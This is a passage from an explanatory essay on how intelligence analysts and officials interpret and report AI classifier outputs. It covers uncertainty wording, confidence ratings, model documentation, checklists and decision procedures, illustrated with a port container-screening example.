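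*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has embraced AI decision support in the past few years. The paper quotes an American admiral saying that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

### Sixteen officials and an imaginary classifier

In January 2024, the Turing Institute's researchers also ran an exercise with 16 senior officials from across the British government. The officials received intelligence assessments about a fictional election security scenario, which supposedly drew on an AI classifier. The researchers had invented the classifier and its outputs but made them technically plausible. They wanted to know how much technical detail the officials would need before they trusted the outputs enough to make a high-stakes decision.

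The officials examined the AI's outputs much more critically than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could explain, and they asked for confirmation from sources they could interpret. A minority wanted to know about the model's past performance and how developers had trained and evaluated it. The officials considered a technical expert in the room essential and also wanted expert briefings beforehand.

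The officials generally trusted AI more to detect events than to establish causes. This distinction is sensible because a classifier might detect that 500 accounts are posting the same false claim about a polling station, but showing that a foreign government is behind them, or that the claim kept voters at home, requires other evidence. The officials were willing to use the output as a reason to investigate, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

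Technical detail also excluded officials without technical knowledge from parts of the discussion, while those with it led the conversation. One official said they knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

This is useful evidence about what officials ask for, but weak evidence about how they would act. Sixteen people discussed one invented scenario together, so their views were not independent. The report describes the results in words such as "generally" rather than in counts. Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. There was also no comparison group, such as eight officials who received the same intelligence attributed to a human source, so the researchers could not measure how much of the caution was due to AI. The exercise also could not show whether the extra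 scrutiny improved anyone's judgment.

The officials had colleagues, an expert and time to talk, which may explain why they were cautious when many people in the experiments on automation bias followed wrong advice. Most of those people were alone and had little time. The same officials might be much less critical at midnight with a queue of alerts.

Refusing to act on AI alone is also a bad rule for some decisions. The port should open a flagged container without waiting for more evidence, because an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than a fire. The officials might well agree, since opening a container is itself a kind of investigation.

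### From many numbers to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages as it moves toward the decision-maker. The analyst starts with error rates at different thresholds and information about the training data, then reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. The analyst combines the two into one rating of "statistical confidence", which helps determine how the final assessment describes the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence.

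For the port's flags, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the reader receives | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures | Sensitivity 90%, false positive rate 5%, precision 15.4%, results by route | Very little |
| Two measures | Accuracy 95%, steady for a year | Which kind of error is common, and on which routes |
| One rating | High statistical confidence | Whether a lower rating would mean poor accuracy or poor consistency |
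| Final assessment | One likelihood and one level of confidence | How much of the judgment depends on the model |

The first reduction is the most harmful because the port's 95% accuracy doesn't show how many of its flags are false alarms. Consistency can be just as misleading, since the number of flags barely changed when smugglers learned to fool the classifier.

The second reduction hides what to do about a weakness. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time every month, and another averages 85% but swings between 70% and 100%. Both might be rated "moderate", but every output from the first model needs a second source, while for the other model it would help to find out what is different about the bad months.

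The final report doesn't show how much its conclusion depends on the model. An error in a classifier's ranking may hardly matter if the classifier only helped an analyst find documents that people then read, but an error could make the whole assessment wrong if the classifier supplied the only evidence of an attack. The officials and analysts whom Hughes and colleagues consulted generally thought that most final reports only need to say that AI was used. A good test of whether to say more is whether the conclusion would change if the model's output were wrong.

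There are good reasons to simplify. Senior officials have little time, and one person interviewed for the report said a report has "gone wrong" if reading it requires any skill. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled with scientific terms, statistics and graphs. A decision-maker who receives 12 technical measures may ignore all of them. Holland Michel also warns that too much information about uncertainty can make decisions worse.

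Hughes and colleagues try to limit the loss by reporting in layers. Everyone gets a plain assessment, and anyone who wants more can ask for a technical annex. They also recommend short, optional briefings by experts just before high-stakes decisions. This plan is weak because it relies on people to ask, and the officials who knew least about AI were the ones left out of the discussion. An analyst should put anything that could change the decision on the front page. For the port, that includes the chance that a flagged container is dangerous and the number of dangerous containers the classifier will probably miss. The formula for calibration can stay in the annex.

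### What "likely" means to a reader

Intelligence reports usually express the chance of an event in words. In 1951, an American estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the CIA official in charge of such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Both Britain and the United States now tie words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts, lists seven terms in a "Probability Yardstick". *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives American analysts its own set of seven. The ranges differ, so a British analyst would call a 42% chance a "realistic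 possibility", while an American analyst would call it "unlikely".

The table applies both scales to the port's four groups of containers. The last column uses the port's break-even threshold of about 2%.

| Share dangerous | British term | American term | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Likely | Likely | Open |
| 24% | Unlikely (nearest term) | Unlikely | Open |
| 6% | Remote chance (nearest term) | Very unlikely | Open |
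| 0.1% | Remote chance | Almost no chance (nearest term) | Load |

The port should open some containers that are "very unlikely" to be dangerous. A manager who reads those words may well load the containers, even after understanding the words exactly as the analyst intended. The lowest term on the British scale covers probabilities up to about 5%, which includes both containers the port should open and containers it should load. Verbal scales can work well for questions such as whether a government will fall, but they are too coarse for rare and serious dangers.

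PHIA prefers words because numbers can seem too precise, and because most intelligence judgments aren't based on quantitative data. The second reason is much weaker for a classifier that the port has tested on thousands of local containers. If the test was small, the analyst can give a range, such as "between 10% and 20%".

Defining the words doesn't ensure that readers use the definitions. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group. Each link was either labelled with a word such as "likely" or drawn with a certain thickness or darkness, and the participants estimated the probability that the person was a member. Their estimates followed the intended probabilities more closely with words than with thickness, but words and darkness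 did not differ significantly. Participants disagreed widely about all three, and sometimes answered differently when an identical link appeared twice. They also didn't fully follow the official definitions of the words. Reading the English terms as a second language may have made the results worse, although earlier studies of native speakers found similar problems.

Dhami and colleagues also review research in which analysts interpreted words meant for probabilities below 10% as much higher probabilities. In an early study, people who used intelligence reports took probability words to mean lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote the reports did. If that is still true, a decision-maker can read a warning in its original wording and still think the risk is lower than the analyst meant.

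Readers understand probability words much better when the numbers appear beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the American probability terms. Without definitions, 32% of their interpretations matched the official ranges. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% did. Offering the definitions in a separate window or a pop-up made little difference, which suggests that other information may also help little if readers have to request it.

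Stating probabilities as numbers can also change what people decide. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave American national security professionals scenarios with probabilities stated in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is some of the best evidence that the format of a report affects a decision, though the scenarios were imaginary. In the same experiments, using numbers made people more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves.

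### Two meanings of "confidence"

In intelligence reports, PHIA's analysts rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low according to how sound its basis is. They consider the quality of the information, how rigorously they have analyzed it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. Confidence in this sense is different from a classifier's score. An analyst can have low confidence in a classifier's score of 0.95 and still have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

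An analyst who copies "95% confidence" from a screen into a report may give the impression that someone has checked the evidence and found it strong. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." According to National Intelligence University, American agencies rarely stated confidence levels before the controversy over a 2002 report on Iraq's weapons, and guidance on using them often came only after problems had occurred.

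For a flagged container, the analyst could write, "This container has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. We have only moderate confidence in that estimate because the last test took place before the new trade route opened." The manager can use the first sentence to decide whether to open the container and the second to see what would improve the estimate.

### Documents that should hold the answers

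Analysts shouldn't have to discover everything about a model themselves. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" that describe how a dataset was created, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed similar "model cards" that describe a model's intended uses, limitations and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people or conditions.

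The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, the input data it needs and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also help users interpret the output and oversee the system. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure how well providers fulfil them.

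Even complete documents can answer only some of an analyst's questions:

| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| What does the score measure? | Model card or instructions for use |
| What did the training data lack? | Datasheet |
| Where does the model fail? | Model card, then a local test |
| Does 80% mean 80% here? | A local test |
| Is this shipper's record current? | Whoever keeps the record |
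| At what probability should we act? | The decision-maker |

In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined model cards, the documents that describe AI models, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. About three-quarters of the cards described how developers had trained the model, but sections on limitations and on evaluation each appeared in fewer than one in five. Many of these models are hobby projects, so commercial products might be better documented.

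Documentation for medical products also has gaps. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared the documents for 12 of Epic's prediction models with published reporting guidelines and found that they typically covered about two-fifths of the applicable items. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documents for 14 AI products that European hospitals can buy for reading medical images. The scores ranged from 6% to 61% of the possible points, with a median of 29%. Hospitals may receive more information in private, but patients and outside researchers can't check it.

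Boyd (2021) asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while working with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. The eleven who had a datasheet describing the dataset opened it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. But they were working in front of a researcher and had few other things to look at, so they may have been more likely to open it than they would be in their ordinary work.

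Everyday behavior is probably worse. In *Life Is Too Short to RTFM*, Blackler, Gomez and colleagues (2016) surveyed 170 people about household products and found that most didn't read the manuals. Intelligence analysts have more reason to read than these consumers do, but they also have deadlines. There is little direct evidence about analysts. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews research on large AI models that express their own uncertainty, and finds it unclear how analysts use that information or how much it affects their trust.

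A port can at least find out whether its own staff have read and understood the documents by asking them what the classifier was not designed to detect. If they can't answer, making the documents longer won't help.

### What surgical checklists achieved

The best evidence on lists of questions comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking whether they have had antibiotics. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% afterwards, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

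Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found almost no change in deaths or complications after 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, introduced surgical checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance, and the complication rate stayed at about 3.8%. The hospitals had reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

Neither study is conclusive, because both compared patients before and after the change, and other improvements could have affected the results. Ontario's death rate was already low, and its figures are statistically compatible with both no benefit and a 20% fall in the odds of death. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran a better-designed trial in Norway, choosing at random the order in which departments at two hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths across both hospitals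 was not statistically significant. The checklist can clearly help, but a government can't count on the same benefit just by ordering hospitals to use it.

Questions about a classifier are also harder to answer. A nurse can check in seconds whether a patient has had antibiotics, and a reminder is useful because the team knows what to do but might forget. Finding out how many dangerous containers the port's classifier misses requires a test, so asking helps only if someone has already run that test, or has the time and authority to delay the decision and run it.

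### Structured thinking and forced reflection

Intelligence agencies use procedures such as the analysis of competing hypotheses to prevent errors in reasoning. Analysts list several explanations, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and look for the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to stop them from noticing only what supports their first idea.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the method on a task with a known correct answer. Analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four imaginary tribes. Those who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) likewise found mixed evidence that the method reduced bias, and noted that trained analysts skipped some of its steps. The method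 may help more with real intelligence problems, which are less tidy. In the 2018 study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

Procedures that make people think before they see or accept AI advice have done somewhat better than explanations alone. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Some participants had to choose for themselves first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these procedures reduced copying of wrong suggestions more than simply showing an explanation did. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that lets its staff choose the software will probably end up without those designs.

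Answering first can make people stubborn, as the experiment with sick aliens suggested. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) saw signs of this among 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A port that makes its inspectors answer first should therefore have another person settle any disagreements with the AI.

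### When a list becomes box-ticking

Critics say that people soon learn to mark a checklist complete without doing what is on it. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital where staff recorded completing the pre-incision checklist every time. On average, the teams did four of its 13 checks, and no team did all of them. A list marked complete can be worse than no list, because the people who receive it may stop checking for themselves.

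The wording of the questions can make this harder. It is easy to answer "Has someone validated the model?" with a yes, whereas "How many dangerous containers did the last local test include, and how many did the classifier miss?" requires two numbers, and everyone can understand the answer "none". Someone who doesn't know should be able to write "unknown" without being blamed, or they will make something up.

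An answer also has to be able to stop the decision. Before the strike in Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed the software's warnings about outdated intelligence. If every possible answer leads to the same action, staff are right to see the question as a formality.

Repetition is another cause of box-ticking. An inspector who had to answer ten questions about each of 585 flagged containers would have 15 seconds per question, with no time left to look at the booking. Most of the answers are the same for every container, so the port can answer those questions once for each version of the classifier. The inspector then has only one or two questions to answer about each container, such as whether the shipper's record is still correct.

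It is hard to measure whether any of this works at a particular organization. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defence ministry's laboratory, describes experiments that were less useful than its researchers had hoped. Often too few people were available for a meaningful result, and after a real decision, nobody knows what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen differently.

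The port has an advantage here because it can use its invented test bookings. It could give inspectors the questions for only a random half of the faulty bookings. If the questions raised the share of faults that inspectors caught from 50% to 70%, the port would need about 93 faulty bookings in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It should also include some sound bookings, because inspectors would catch more faults even if the questions only made them suspicious of everything.
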